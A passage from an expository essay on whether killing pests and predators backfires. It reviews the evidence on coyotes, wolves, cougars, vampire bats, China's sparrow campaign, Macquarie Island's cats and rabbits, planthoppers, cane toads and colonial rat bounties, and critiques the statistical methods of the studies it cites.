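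Researchers can adjust for the number of predators, but they rarely know it well. The number killed may track true abundance better than the official estimate does, in which case killing will still appear to increase losses after the adjustment. Comparing this year's losses with last year's killing does not remove this bias, because a county with many coyotes one year usually has many the next. If agents act only after unusually bad years, killing will instead look more effective than it is, because losses tend to fall after such years anyway.

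### Coyotes

A popular argument against killing coyotes is that the survivors breed faster and soon outnumber the original population. Faster breeding is plausible, given how coyotes live. *Coyote Population Processes Revisited* (Knowlton and Gese, 1995) reports that groups of two to seven adults defend territories across most suitable land. Each group tries to raise one litter a year, and usually only its dominant animals succeed. Other adults wait for a breeding position, leave, or live alone in the gaps between territories.

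Because the number of litters depends on the number of territories, a cull can raise the number of pups per adult without adding any pups. Suppose 100 territories each have five adults and one litter of five pups. If hunters kill 200 of the 500 adults but leave a breeding pair in every territory, the remaining 300 still produce 500 pups, so pups per adult rise from 1 to about 1.7.

For the population to end up larger, coyotes would have to produce more pups in total, or more of the pups would have to survive. Both could increase. In Curlew Valley, Utah, the average litter varied from fewer than four pups to more than eight, depending on food. In populations that nobody hunts, few young coyotes join the adults. Knowlton and Gese cite one in eastern Washington where fewer than 10% did.

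They also say that coyotes could in theory triple or quadruple in a year, but that growth above about 82% is unusual. In the Ricker model, a cull can raise the count only if each uncrowded survivor gives rise to more than about 2.7 animals, a threshold between those rates. Even when culling doesn't raise their numbers, coyotes are hard to reduce. In a closed population that can grow by 82% a year, managers would have to kill about 45% of the animals every year to keep numbers low, and 75% if it could quadruple.

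Field evidence for compensatory breeding is mixed. In *Effect of Predator Control on Coyote Age Structure, Weight, and Reproduction*, Anderson, Stoneberg and colleagues checked the ovaries of female coyotes killed in three parts of Montana in the 1990s for the scars that ovulation leaves. In the largest area, about 2,700 km² with a history of heavy control, 41% of juvenile females had ovulated, compared with 7% in each of the other areas. All 15 adult females examined there had ovulated, compared with 67% and 86% elsewhere. But a female that ovulates may raise no pups, and because heavy control began before the study, nobody knows how these coyotes bred without it.

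At the Savannah River Site, a 780 km² federal reserve in South Carolina, trappers removed coyotes intensively from 2010 to 2012. Kilgo, Shaw and colleagues (2017), in *Reproductive characteristics of a coyote population before and during exploitation*, examined 235 females from the site. In the year before trapping, 39% of adults, 25% of yearlings and no juveniles had been pregnant, and adults averaged 2.1 pups per female. Trapping then reduced the population's capacity to breed, rather than increasing it, because it left a larger share of juveniles, which rarely breed. Kilgo and colleagues concluded that immigration mattered much more to the recovery than extra breeding did.

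Trapping reduced coyote numbers at the site for as long as it lasted. Gaya, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated population model of a high-density coyote population in South Carolina*, estimated 50 coyotes per 100 km² before trapping, 14 in 2012 and about 44 by 2014. After trapping ended, the population grew by about 77% a year, close to the fastest growth that Knowlton and Gese consider usual. That growth is hard to explain by breeding alone, since so few of the young females bred. Kierepka, Kilgo and Rhodes (2017), in *Effect of compensatory immigration on the genetic structure of coyotes*, found genetic signs of both immigration and reproduction.

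Immigration probably also explains an odd result from Montana. In the smallest area there (140 km²), hunters killed 64 coyotes per 100 km² a year, more than the whole density at the Savannah River Site before trapping, yet Anderson and colleagues found no increase in breeding. Many of the coyotes shot had presumably just arrived.

The timing of the count matters here too. *Impacts of Mesopredator Control on Conservation of Mesopredators and Their Prey* reports that surveyors found 78% fewer coyote droppings after a three-year removal. They searched each May, and the trapping had ended in April. An autumn survey might have found a much smaller drop.

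Morin (2015) identified individual coyotes in Virginia from DNA in their droppings. In Bath County, only 44% of the animals survived and stayed from one half-year to the next, which would leave about 20% after a full year, yet the population persisted. Wheeldon (2020) notes in *Population Dynamics of Eastern Coyotes in Southeastern Ontario* that it is not fully understood how the mechanisms that compensate for such losses fit together.

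The broadest evidence that hunting might increase coyote numbers comes from Remington Moll, Roland Kays and two other ecologists, who analysed pictures from 4,587 camera traps across the United States. In average habitat, they estimated that local abundance was about three times as high where coyote hunting was legal as where it was not. The University of New Hampshire's *Nationwide coyote surveys highlight how hunting by humans may increase* presents the study as a warning that hunting may be counterproductive.

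This comparison cannot show that hunting caused the difference. The researchers knew the hunting rules for only about a third of the camera sites and did not know how many coyotes people had killed. Places that forbid hunting differ in many ways from places that allow it, and officials may be more willing to allow it where coyotes are common. The result was clear when the model used the habitat within 100 m of each camera, but not when it used the habitat within 5 km. The cameras ran from late August to early November, when many young coyotes leave home, so some of the extra animals may have been passing through.

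Coyotes clearly compensate for culling, and in open country their numbers recover fast enough to undo a short campaign within a couple of years. The evidence that they overcompensate is weak. The University of Georgia's *Coyote populations surge, rebound quickly* reports that numbers sometimes "even spiked" after removals, but by 2014 the population at the Savannah River Site had settled about 12% below its starting density.

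### Wolves

Wolves returned to the northern Rocky Mountains in the 1980s, and the government reintroduced more in 1995. By 2012, Montana, Idaho and Wyoming had over 1,500. As wolves spread, they killed more livestock, and agents and ranchers killed more wolves in response.

Wielgus and Peebles (2014), in *Effects of Wolf Mortality on Livestock Depredations*, tested whether this killing worked by comparing the number of livestock that wolves killed each year in the three states with the number of wolves that people had killed the year before. They reported that for each extra wolf killed, losses the next year were 5–6% higher for cattle and 4% higher for sheep. Losses declined only when people killed more than about 25% of the wolves. They suggested that killing wolves breaks up packs and leads to more breeding pairs, which may cause most of the livestock losses because the pairs have to stay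 near their dens.

The 5% figure needs care even if the model is right. Leaving out a negligible term for the number of cattle, their best equation is

log μ = 1.307 + 0.0508K + 0.0798B − 0.00134KB,

where μ is the expected number of cattle lost in a state, and K and B are the wolves killed and the breeding pairs present the year before. One more wolf killed changes log μ by 0.0508 − 0.00134B. The increase of about 5% therefore applies to a state with no breeding pairs at all. With 20 pairs it is about 2.4%, at 38 pairs it disappears, and with 50 pairs each wolf killed goes with about 1.6% fewer cattle lost. The 4% for sheep comes from a more complicated equation, the last of 53 that they tried, and strictly applies to a state with no wolves, cattle or sheep.

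A larger problem is that almost everything in the data was increasing. Wielgus and Peebles compared each year's livestock losses with the previous year's wolf killing, so that the losses could not have caused the killing, but this precaution fails in a growing population. Suppose 100 wolves would increase by 30% a year if left alone, and every ten wolves kill one cow a year. Agents shoot 10% of the wolves each year, so the population grows by 17% instead. The number of wolves shot rises every year, and the number of cattle killed the following year rises in exact proportion. But after five years there are 219 wolves instead of 371, and losses are 41% lower than they would have been without the shooting.

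*Wolf Lethal Control and Livestock Depredations* (Poudyal, Baral and Asah, 2016) reanalysed the same data. The new model added a straight-line trend over time and the previous year's losses, included killing in both the current and the previous year, and dropped the KB term. The result reversed, with each wolf killed associated with 1.9% fewer cattle and 3.4% fewer sheep lost the next year. Within the same year, each wolf killed was still associated with 2.2% more sheep lost. Poudyal and colleagues say this could mean that attacks prompted the killing or that hunted wolves attacked more.

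Kompaniyets and Evans (2017), in *Modeling the relationship between wolf control and cattle depredation*, reversed the result again. They objected that neither earlier model allowed for differences between the states or for the S-shaped growth of a population colonising new land. When they gave each state its own curve over time, the link between killing and losses became positive. Adding terms for the states and a curve over time to Poudyal and colleagues' model also changed its estimate for the previous year's killing from negative to positive.

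| Model of cattle losses | Which year's killing | How losses can change over time for other reasons | Change in losses per wolf killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wielgus and Peebles | Previous | No trend | About +5% with no breeding pairs, 0 at 38 pairs |
| Poudyal and colleagues | Previous (and current) | One straight line for all states | −1.9% |
| The same, extended by Kompaniyets and Evans | Previous (and current) | A curve, with differences between states | Positive |
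| Kompaniyets and Evans | Current | A separate curve for each state | About +7% in year 10, 0 around year 24 |

The results therefore depended most on how each model represented the growth that would have happened anyway. The best way to represent it can't be determined from the data, because wolf numbers, the killing of wolves and livestock losses all rose together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Single observations could also change the results substantially. Wolves in Wyoming killed 124 cattle in 2006 and no more than 54 in any other year. In Poudyal and colleagues' equation, a figure of 124 instead of 50 multiplies the next year's expected losses by more than four. When Kompaniyets and Evans left out Wyoming's figures for 2006 and 2007, that model's prediction error fell by almost 98% by their measure.

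Kompaniyets and Evans do not think that killing wolves increases losses. They argue that more wolves led to more attacks, which led agents to kill more wolves, and that killing reduced losses only once the population had nearly stopped growing. This explanation is reasonable, and their model fits the data best. But the model relates losses to killing in the same year, and each attack may prompt agents to kill the wolves responsible, so its estimates can't isolate the effect of killing, including the apparent benefit in the last few years.

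Data on individual packs are more useful, since agents usually go after the pack that attacked. Poudyal and colleagues cite a study by Bradley and co-authors in the same three states, which found that killing part of a pack reduced further attacks by 29% over five years compared with leaving it alone, and killing the whole pack reduced them by 79%. Managers decided which packs to remove, so those figures may be biased too, and they don't rule out more attacks by other packs. A rebound in wolf numbers seems unlikely. Kompaniyets and Evans cite an analysis by Creel and Rotella in which hunting did not reduce wolves' natural mortality and sometimes seemed to add to it.

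The claim that each wolf killed increases losses by 4–6% was therefore an artefact of the model, and the estimate of a 1.9% reduction is hardly more reliable. Removing a whole pack probably protects nearby livestock for some years. It is still unclear how killing wolves affects losses across a whole state.

### Cougars

Peebles, Wielgus and colleagues had already made a similar claim about cougars in Washington State in *Effects of Remedial Sport Hunting on Cougar Complaints and Livestock Depredations* (2013). They used records from 39 counties and 136 game management units for 2005 to 2010, and found that areas where hunters had killed more cougars had more attacks on livestock the next year. They proposed social disruption as the reason. An adult male normally keeps other males out of much of his range, and after hunters shoot him, young males may move in, roam more widely and come closer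 to farms and houses.

Some of these steps have support. *Effects of hunting on cougar spatial organization* reports that males in a heavily hunted area had larger ranges that overlapped more, and it cites earlier work in which young cougars used land near houses more than adults did. *Hunting as a management tool?* used long-term records of cougars killed by people. It reports that cougars killed after conflicts were mostly younger than those killed by hunters, and that conflict was higher where there was more trophy hunting. The age difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because young cougars have to leave home and cross unfamiliar land whether or not anyone hunts, and trophy hunters may prefer large adults, which would make the hunted animals older.

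Washington is also a clear example of complaints leading to killing. *No Place for Predators?* recounts that after voters banned hunting cougars with hounds, officials tried other ways to keep up the number killed. They lengthened the season by six months, doubled the bag limit and included cougar licences in packages for deer and elk hunters. The state had sold about 1,000 cougar licences a year before the ban, but now tens of thousands of hunters could shoot a cougar.

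As complaints rose, many people concluded that cougars were multiplying, and lawmakers authorised extra hunts for public safety. Meanwhile, the biologist Catherine Lambert found that people had shot nearly half of the 52 cougars she was tracking by radio collar, which suggested that the population might be in serious trouble. Officials who judged cougar numbers by complaints could have kept increasing the hunt while the population shrank.

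This history makes the results of Peebles and colleagues hard to interpret. If the same counties have many complaints year after year and hunters kill more cougars there, last year's killing will predict this year's complaints even if hunting has no effect on them. Peebles and colleagues accounted for estimated cougar numbers, but those estimates could easily miss real differences between areas. Wielgus and Peebles used the cougar study's statistical method for wolves, so some of the criticism also applies to their wolf study. A long upward trend is less of a concern in the cougar study's six years of data than in the wolf study's twenty-five, but lasting differences between counties are a greater concern.

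*The Elephant in the room* compares California, which does not allow sport hunting of cougars, with ten western states that do, and finds no difference in the share of cattle and sheep lost to cougars. The hunting states should have lost a smaller share if hunting greatly reduced attacks, or a larger share if social disruption were a strong and general effect. Higher rates of killing cougars were associated with greater losses of calves within Oregon, and of sheep and lambs within Utah. Disruption or reverse causation could explain these associations, but so could chance, since testing many combinations of state and livestock is likely to turn up a few.

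Hunting might also reduce the number of cougars while making each remaining one more likely to come into conflict with people, so total conflict could go up or down. Male cougars sometimes kill cubs that are not their own. If new males keep arriving to replace those that were shot, more cubs may die, and the population could fall by more than the number shot. There is fairly good evidence that heavy hunting changes the ages and movements of the cougars in an area. It is unclear whether farmers lose more livestock as a result, but the comparison with California gives them little reason to expect sport hunting to protect their animals.

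### Vampire bats and rabies

Common vampire bats feed on blood and range from Mexico to Argentina. *Spatial expansions and travelling waves of rabies in vampire bats* calls them the most important source of rabies in people and animals in Latin America. *Quantifying Spillover Risk with an Integrated Bat-Rabies Dynamic Modeling Framework* cites estimates that the disease kills tens of thousands of livestock a year, at a cost of $30 million to $50 million. Control teams often catch bats, smear them with a poisonous paste and let them go, so that other bats in the roost swallow the poison while grooming them.

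Whether culling can end an outbreak depends on how the virus spreads. Suppose an infected bat passes the virus to each of the other N bats in its colony at a rate β, and infected bats die at a rate γ. One infected bat then infects about βN/γ others. The outbreak dies out if this number is below 1, so a cull that reduces the colony to fewer than γ/β bats should end it. But if a bat has close contact with about the same number of others whatever the colony's size, the number it infects does not depend on N, and the virus spreads just as well in a smaller colony.

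Fieldwork in Peru supports the second possibility. Streicker and colleagues (2012), in *Ecological and anthropogenic drivers of rabies exposure in vampire bats*, tested bats from 20 colonies for antibodies, which show that a bat has been exposed to the virus. Exposure did not depend on colony size, and culls during the study did not reduce it. Young bats had the highest rates of exposure, but the culls mainly removed adults.

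Streicker later worked on a larger study, *Effects of culling vampire bats on the spatial spread and spillover* (Viana, Benavides and colleagues, 2023), which analysed a two-year cull over a wide area of Peru where rabies was exceptionally common. The cull reduced bat numbers but not rabies cases in livestock. The team also used virus genomes to reconstruct how the disease had spread. Culling before the virus arrived slowed its spread, but culling where it was already present sped it up.

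Viana and colleagues suggest that culling makes bats move around more, similar to the perturbation effect in badgers. Survivors can take the virus with them only if they leave an infected area. This genetic evidence is better than a correlation between killing and losses, because researchers can trace the virus's movements from its genomes independently of decisions to cull. Still, nobody randomized the timing of the culls, and teams may have reacted to outbreaks in places where the virus was already spreading fast.

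If the finding holds, an average over all culls would be a poor guide for managers, since it would combine helpful culls with harmful ones. Managers' usual practice would also be a bad one, because farmers tend to ask for a cull after their cattle start dying, when the virus has already arrived.

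## Case histories of species removed, poisoned or introduced

In the culls described so far, most of the harm came from the culled species itself, because the survivors bred, moved or mixed. Removing or introducing a species can also cause harm through other species, such as the insects that a removed species used to eat, and a bounty can cause harm through the people who collect it. The best-known examples each come from a single country or island.

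A case history can be good evidence of how harm came about if someone tested a step in the process or saw the damage follow the intervention from place to place. It can't show how often such harm occurs, because researchers may be more likely to write up disasters. If 20 of 1,000 programmes end in disaster, and researchers write up all of those but only 3% of the rest, 41% of the 49 published histories will describe disasters, although the true rate is 2%.

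### The sparrow campaign in China

In 1955 farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows were eating their grain, and he added the birds to a list of four pests to eliminate, with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Biologists objected. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that sparrows eat grain in winter, but insects can make up 70–80% of the diet of young birds. The biologist Zhu Xi warned that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of Prussia's sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds. Mao went ahead, and in 1958 millions of people destroyed nests and banged pots to keep sparrows in the air until they died of exhaustion.

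Nobody knows how many birds died. Frank and colleagues give a figure of about two billion for 1958 and 1959, while Salvador (2023) suggests several hundred million. According to VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of Frank's co-authors, researchers distrust the official total because local officials had political reasons to inflate it. Reports of insect outbreaks spread in 1959, and in March 1960 Mao replaced sparrows on the list with bedbugs. Frank and colleagues had difficulty finding formal confirmation of the common claim that China then imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union.

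The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people. Historians had long suspected that the campaign contributed, but the government was also forcing farmers into communes, moving labour out of agriculture and taking too much grain from the countryside. To separate the sparrows' part from the rest, Frank and colleagues compared counties that probably had many sparrows with counties that probably had few. They had no counts of the birds from the 1950s, so they gave each county a suitability score, based on its climate and other conditions and on where people see sparrows today. For harvests they used county gazetteers, local histories published decades later, when officials had less reason to exaggerate. Their equation is

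Y = βₜS + φ + λₜ + ε,

where Y is a county's harvest in year t and S is its suitability score. The term φ allows for lasting differences between counties, λₜ for anything that affected all counties equally that year, and ε for everything else. The coefficient βₜ measures how much the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring counties had changed since 1957, the year before the campaign.

The gap in harvests between high- and low-scoring counties changed little before 1958, but harvests then fell further in the high-scoring counties. For each standard deviation increase in the score, a county lost an extra 3,129 tonnes of rice a year (5.3% of the average harvest) and 1,145 tonnes of wheat (8.7%) between 1958 and 1961. Harvests of sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, rose in the same counties. However, farmers may have planted more sweet potatoes because the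 government began allowing them on private plots in 1960.

The averages for the two halves of the sample give a rougher picture:

| Average per county | Low suitability, 1954–57 | Low suitability, 1958–61 | High suitability, 1954–57 | High suitability, 1958–61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice (tonnes) | 60,430 | 52,810 | 55,800 | 41,520 |
| Wheat (tonnes) | 9,030 | 7,700 | 14,730 | 12,240 |
| Share of crop taken by the state | 25.5% | 32.4% | 21.5% | 29.2% |
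| Deaths per 1,000 people a year | 11.8 | 17.9 | 12.3 | 21.2 |

Rice fell by 26% in the high-suitability counties and 13% in the others, while wheat fell by 17% and 15% respectively. The high-suitability counties lost more tonnes of wheat mainly because they had grown more of it, so an equal percentage fall everywhere would have produced most of the gap. These averages don't follow exactly the same counties throughout, and Frank and colleagues also found a relative fall when they analysed total output in logarithms, which measure proportional change. Still, the evidence looks stronger for rice than for wheat.

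In both periods, the state took a smaller share of the harvest in the counties most suitable for sparrows than in other counties, but its share rose slightly more in the sparrow-suitable counties. Frank and colleagues think officials raised quotas in these counties because they expected the campaign to increase yields there. In 1960, Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin was still saying that yields were growing steadily and that the campaign had clearly succeeded. If Frank and colleagues are right, the mistaken belief that killing sparrows would raise yields did harm twice, first by leading officials to remove the birds and then by leading them to set quotas for larger harvests than farmers had been able to grow. Frank and colleagues doubt that the loss of sparrows would have caused so many deaths without the quotas.

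They estimate that the campaign accounts for about 20% of the grain lost in the famine and for 1.95 million deaths, or 6.5% of the total. These totals are much less certain than the differences between counties. A comparison between counties can't detect harm that affected all of them equally, so the calculation assumes that a county with a score of zero lost nothing and that losses rose in proportion to the score. The true loss was larger if locusts flew from high-scoring counties into low-scoring ones, and smaller if high-scoring counties suffered more for some other reason. The estimate of deaths also depends heavily on 1960. Over the whole period from 1958 to 1961, the link between the continuous score and the death rate is not statistically significant, although the simpler difference between high-scoring and low-scoring counties is.

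Other policies are the most obvious alternative explanation. Provinces that reported killing more sparrows per square kilometre also had more people eating in communal dining halls, which some researchers blame for part of the famine (correlation 0.44, p = 0.026). Frank and colleagues attribute this correlation to a few unusual provinces, and their results held after they adjusted for dining halls, steel production and other measures of political zeal. They adjusted for these only at the province level, so they could have missed differences between counties.

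The study also has no data on insects, so it can't show that pests multiplied most where the sparrows had been. A simulation by Frank and colleagues, using equations like Volterra's, produced losses of a similar size, but it assumed that birds control the pests. Frank and colleagues call the house sparrow the dominant species, whereas Salvador says the campaign nearly wiped out the tree sparrow, which is the common sparrow in most of China. If the scores describe where house sparrows live, they may be a poor guide to where the campaign killed the most birds.

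The campaign probably reduced harvests, and by that measure it backfired. Biologists had predicted insect outbreaks, and the pattern in the rice counties is hard to explain by a general collapse of farming. The figure of two million deaths is best read as a rough estimate that depends on several assumptions.

### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island lies about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica. Sealers had brought cats there by the early nineteenth century and rabbits about 60 years later. By the 1970s the cats were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year. In 1978 rangers began using the myxoma virus, which causes a deadly disease in rabbits, to reduce their numbers. The rangers removed the last cat in 2000.

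Rabbit numbers then rose sharply, and the rabbits stripped much of the island's vegetation. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues documented the damage in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (2009), using satellite images and measurements of plots on the ground. They concluded that cats had been keeping rabbit numbers down, and that removing the cats had caused changes across the whole landscape even though the virus programme was still running. They estimated that further conservation work would cost more than A$24 million.

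Researchers agree that the damage occurred but disagree about its cause. Dowding, Murphy and colleagues, in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, pointed out that virus control had weakened at almost the same time. No new stocks of the virus were available from early 1999 to late 2000. The manufacturer produced a final batch in October 2000, which expired in 2002, but rangers used it until 2006. Twenty years of low rabbit numbers had also let the plants recover, so the rabbits had plenty of food, and several warm autumns may have helped their young survive.

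Dowding and colleagues also doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Cats were already on the island when rabbits became established, and rabbits were abundant in the 1970s, when nobody was controlling either species effectively. Bergstrom and colleagues had estimated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits a year, which was all or most of the island's rabbits. Dowding and colleagues replied that this estimate ignored breeding. At 19.3 young per breeding female each year, 2,000 females would produce almost 40,000.

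The history before 1978 is weaker evidence than it looks. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues argue in their reply, *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, that cats had plenty of seabirds to eat when the rabbits arrived. By 1997 seabirds were so scarce that rabbits were the cats' main food. Cats might also control a rabbit population that disease has already made small, even if they can't control a large one. Dowding and colleagues consider this possible but say there is no evidence for or against it.

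The original models had treated the virus as simply present or absent. For the reply, Bergstrom and colleagues obtained records of how many rabbits the rangers had infected each year by shooting them with virus-soaked air-gun pellets. They then modelled the number of rabbits, N, from 1991 to 2006. With one set of rabbit counts, the result was

log₁₀N = constant + 0.165C − 0.00034H,

where C is 1 if there were no cats and 0 otherwise, and H is the number of rabbits hit that year. Removing the cats therefore multiplied the rabbits by 10^0.165, or about 1.46, which Bergstrom and colleagues translate into some 20,000 extra rabbits. With another set of counts, the figure was about 40,000. They describe the effect of the virus as small in the first model, and it was not statistically significant in the second.

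But 0.00034 is the effect of hitting only one rabbit. The first model predicts that if rangers who had been hitting 500 rabbits a year stopped, the rabbit population would increase by 48%, slightly more than if the cats were removed. The reply therefore attributes more to the virus than its wording suggests.

The data also make it hard to separate the effect of losing the cats from that of losing the virus. Because the last batch of virus had expired, Bergstrom and colleagues set H to 1 for every year from 2003 to 2006. That left only 2001 and 2002 as years with a working virus programme but no cats, and there were no years with cats but no working programme. The model also omits the recovery of the vegetation. Losing the cats probably contributed to the increase, but no analysis of these years can reliably show how much. The Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *Watching Macquarie Island transform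 after a massive intervention* lists the loss of the cats among several likely causes. Springer (2016), in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, puts more weight on the virus and the food supply, but he had also co-written the criticism by Dowding and colleagues.

The cat programme did not backfire, whatever caused the rabbit boom. It was meant to protect seabirds, and grey petrels were breeding on the island by May 2000, after an absence of more than 80 years. The damage to the vegetation was a side effect. Managers had foreseen this possibility, but according to Bergstrom and colleagues they gave it a single sentence in their plan for removing the cats. The plan relied on continued rabbit control, and nobody knew then that the virus would run out.

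The remedy was to remove the rabbits, rats and mice as well. Dowding and colleagues say managers had intended to do this once they had suitable methods, so the A$24 million was not spent only to correct a mistake with the cats. Helicopters began dropping poisoned bait in June 2010, but bad weather stopped the work after they had covered 8% of the island. Workers found 960 dead animals, including seabirds that had scavenged poisoned carcasses.

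Before trying again in 2011, the team released a different rabbit virus, which killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits without poisoning the birds that ate them. Helicopters then baited the whole island twice. Hunters with dogs expected to find more than a hundred surviving rabbits but found and killed only 13, including a litter of four. Teams kept searching until March 2014, covering more than 92,000 km on foot. Even with the virus, poison was implicated in the deaths of at least 500 brown skuas, according to the Threatened Species Recovery Hub.

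The government declared the eradication a success in April 2014. Ten years later, Duigan and Plibersek (2024), the responsible Tasmanian and federal ministers, reported lush vegetation on once-barren slopes and the return of burrowing petrels. *Ridding Macquarie Island of pests pays off as seabirds come back* (2024) also reports that seabirds are returning, but says the recovery has only just begun.

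### Mesopredator release

Removing a large predator may let a smaller one multiply and do more damage, an effect ecologists call mesopredator release. On New Zealand's Little Barrier Island, feral cats and Pacific rats both preyed on Cook's petrel, a native seabird. Conservationists had removed the cats by 1980. According to the NZ Herald, Matt Rayner, then a doctoral student, found that 32% of breeding burrows produced a fledged chick when both predators were present, but only 9% did after the cats had gone. His explanation was that the cats had been suppressing the rats.

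There is a good case that the rats caused the low breeding success. Comparing different periods on one island is normally weak evidence, but breeding success rose again after conservationists removed the rats too. The effect of the rats also varied with height above sea level, which would be hard to explain by a change at sea that affected every burrow.

Removing the cats clearly reduced the number of chicks, but it may not have reduced the number of petrels overall. Cats kill adult birds, whereas Pacific rats are small and mainly threaten eggs and chicks. Suppose that 40% of fledged chicks survive to breed. A fall from 32 to 9 fledglings per 100 pairs then means about nine fewer future breeders for every 200 adults, or 4.6%. If cats had been killing more than 4.6% of the adults each year, the petrels were still better off without them.

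*Niche partitioning in a guild of invasive mammalian predators* describes a test in which trappers removed 17 cats and 18 ferrets from one site in three weeks. As a result, the area that cats used fell by 82% and the area that ferrets used fell by 76%. Stoats had not been recorded there before, but six months later they appeared at 14% of the monitoring stations. Mesopredator release predicts this, but the test involved only one treated site and few stoats, so the stoats could have arrived for another reason.

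Other experiments have found no mesopredator release. In *Terrestrial mesopredators did not increase after top-predator removal*, Castle, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe a large-scale test in Australia in which smaller predators did not increase. They attribute the mixed evidence elsewhere largely to weak study designs, and note that even earlier large experiments had not stopped animals from moving between treated and untreated areas. Managers therefore can't assume that removing a predator will cause mesopredator release, but it is worth checking for beforehand.

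### Planthoppers in Indonesian rice

The brown planthopper is a small insect that sucks sap from rice and can kill whole fields. It was a minor pest in tropical Asia until the 1970s, when farmers began growing new high-yielding varieties with more fertiliser and insecticide. Indonesia subsidised the insecticides heavily. After farmers sprayed, the planthoppers came back in larger numbers, and many farmers sprayed again.

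Spiders and predatory bugs eat planthoppers, and most of the insecticides killed these predators too. Planthoppers lay their eggs inside the rice plant, where spray often doesn't reach them, so the next generation hatched into a field with few predators. The Volterra principle describes this situation.

In a study published in 1984, the entomologist Peter Kenmore and co-workers tested the explanation in the Philippines by comparing sprayed with unsprayed rice and using cages to keep predators away from planthoppers. Planthoppers became much more abundant after spraying, and they survived better where predators could not reach them. The cages separated the loss of predators from any other effect of the chemicals. In Java, William Settle and co-workers showed in 1996 how predators build up in unsprayed fields. Early in the season, before pests arrive, the predators eat harmless insects that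 feed on decaying plants and plankton. An early spray can therefore disrupt this build-up when there are hardly any pests to kill.

The loss of predators probably explains only part of planthopper outbreaks. In laboratory work around 1980, S. Chelliah and E. A. Heinrichs found that low doses of some insecticides made planthoppers lay more eggs. Fertiliser can also make rice more nourishing for them, and closely spaced crops throughout the year give them a continuous supply of food. These causes may add to one another, but the predator experiments show that spraying alone could create an outbreak.

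After serious pest outbreaks in Java, President Suharto banned 57 insecticide products from use on rice in November 1986. The government ended insecticide subsidies by early 1989 and began training farmers to check for pests and predators before spraying. Insecticide use fell sharply, and rice production continued to grow. If the chemicals had been protecting the crop, the cut should have caused serious losses.

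It is harder to say how much the policy itself reduced planthoppers, because every part of the country changed at once. IR64, a new rice variety with some resistance, also spread in those years. The training may have contributed little. The economists Gershon Feder, Rinku Murgai and Jaime Quizon followed Indonesian farmers through the 1990s and found no significant effect of the training on yields or pesticide use. Large outbreaks returned to Java around 2010, after insecticide use had risen again. This fits the original explanation, but the weather or a loss of resistance in the rice could also have caused them.

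### Cane toads and wolfsnails

In 1935 the sugar industry's research bureau in Queensland, Australia, imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles whose larvae were destroying cane roots. Supporters relied on a study of toads in Puerto Rico by Raquel Dexter, who had found many harmful insects in their stomachs. Her study showed what toads ate, but not whether they reduced the number of beetles in the fields. The naturalist Walter Froggatt warned that the toads might become pests themselves, and the federal government stopped further releases but soon allowed them again.

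In Queensland the beetle larvae lived underground and the adults fed mostly in trees, so the toads could seldom reach either. Nobody ran a controlled trial, so the toads may have helped a little, but growers continued to have serious beetle problems until they adopted new insecticides in the 1940s.

The evidence that the toads harmed native animals is much better. The toads are poisonous, and they spread slowly across the north, so ecologists could count predators at a site before and after the toads arrived. On the Daly River, Sean Doody and co-workers recorded declines of more than 80% in yellow-spotted monitors, large lizards that die after biting toads. The declines followed the toads' arrival, at different times in different places, so a bad year across the region can't explain them.

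Richard Shine concluded in a 2010 review, however, that many native species had suffered little, and that some had benefited because the toads killed their predators. Some predator populations recovered as animals learned or evolved to avoid toads. Counting only beetles would not have detected either the harm to native species or the benefits.

The rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail from the south-eastern United States, did even more lasting damage. Governments brought it to Hawaii in 1955, and later to other Pacific islands, to control the giant African snail, which eats crops. The wolfsnail reached Moorea, in French Polynesia, in 1977. Bryan Clarke, James Murray and Michael Johnson, who had studied Moorea's native tree snails for years, mapped its advance. The native snails disappeared as it spread, even in intact forest. About ten years after the introduction, all seven of the island's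 *Partula* tree snail species seemed to be extinct in the wild, though some survived in captivity.

It is uncertain whether the wolfsnail controlled the giant African snail. Giant African snails became less common on some islands after the wolfsnail arrived, but they also declined in places without it, possibly because of disease. Laure Civeyrel and Daniel Simberloff reviewed the evidence in 1996 and found no convincing case that the wolfsnail was responsible for the decline. Even if it had worked, a species it wiped out could not have been restored if none survived elsewhere.

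### Bounties in Hanoi and Delhi

In 1902 the French colonial government of Hanoi was worried about plague, and rats were thriving in the city's new sewers. The historian Michael Vann reconstructed the government's campaign against them from colonial records in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003). Officials first hired rat-catchers, who killed thousands of rats a day, and more than 20,000 on one day, with no obvious effect on the rat population. The government then offered residents one cent for each rat's tail.

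Officials began to notice live rats without tails. People were cutting off the tails for the bounty and releasing the rats to breed and supply more. Others brought in rats from outside the city, and inspectors found people raising them on the outskirts. The government abandoned the bounty, and plague broke out in the city the following year.

The government wanted fewer rats but paid for tails, which is a simple case of reward misspecification. Breeding rats is profitable if raising one costs less than the one-cent bounty, and a higher bounty makes it more profitable. The tailless rats and the farms are direct evidence that people responded to this incentive. But nobody counted the rats in the city, so we can't tell from Vann's history whether the bounty increased their number. Some residents presumably killed rats for the money, and farmed rats add to the problem only if they escape or their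 owners release them.

In the better-known story about Delhi, British officials paid for dead cobras, people began breeding them, and when the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their now worthless snakes. The German economist Horst Siebert made the story famous with his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*, but no known record from the time establishes that the breeding or the release took place.

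## How often pest control works, and what the successes have in common

Case histories like those of the cane toad and the wolfsnail can't show how often pest control goes wrong. For that, we need records that cover successes as well as failures. Biologists have fairly good records of this kind for islands and biological control, but much poorer ones for predator control and disease culls.

### Clearing islands

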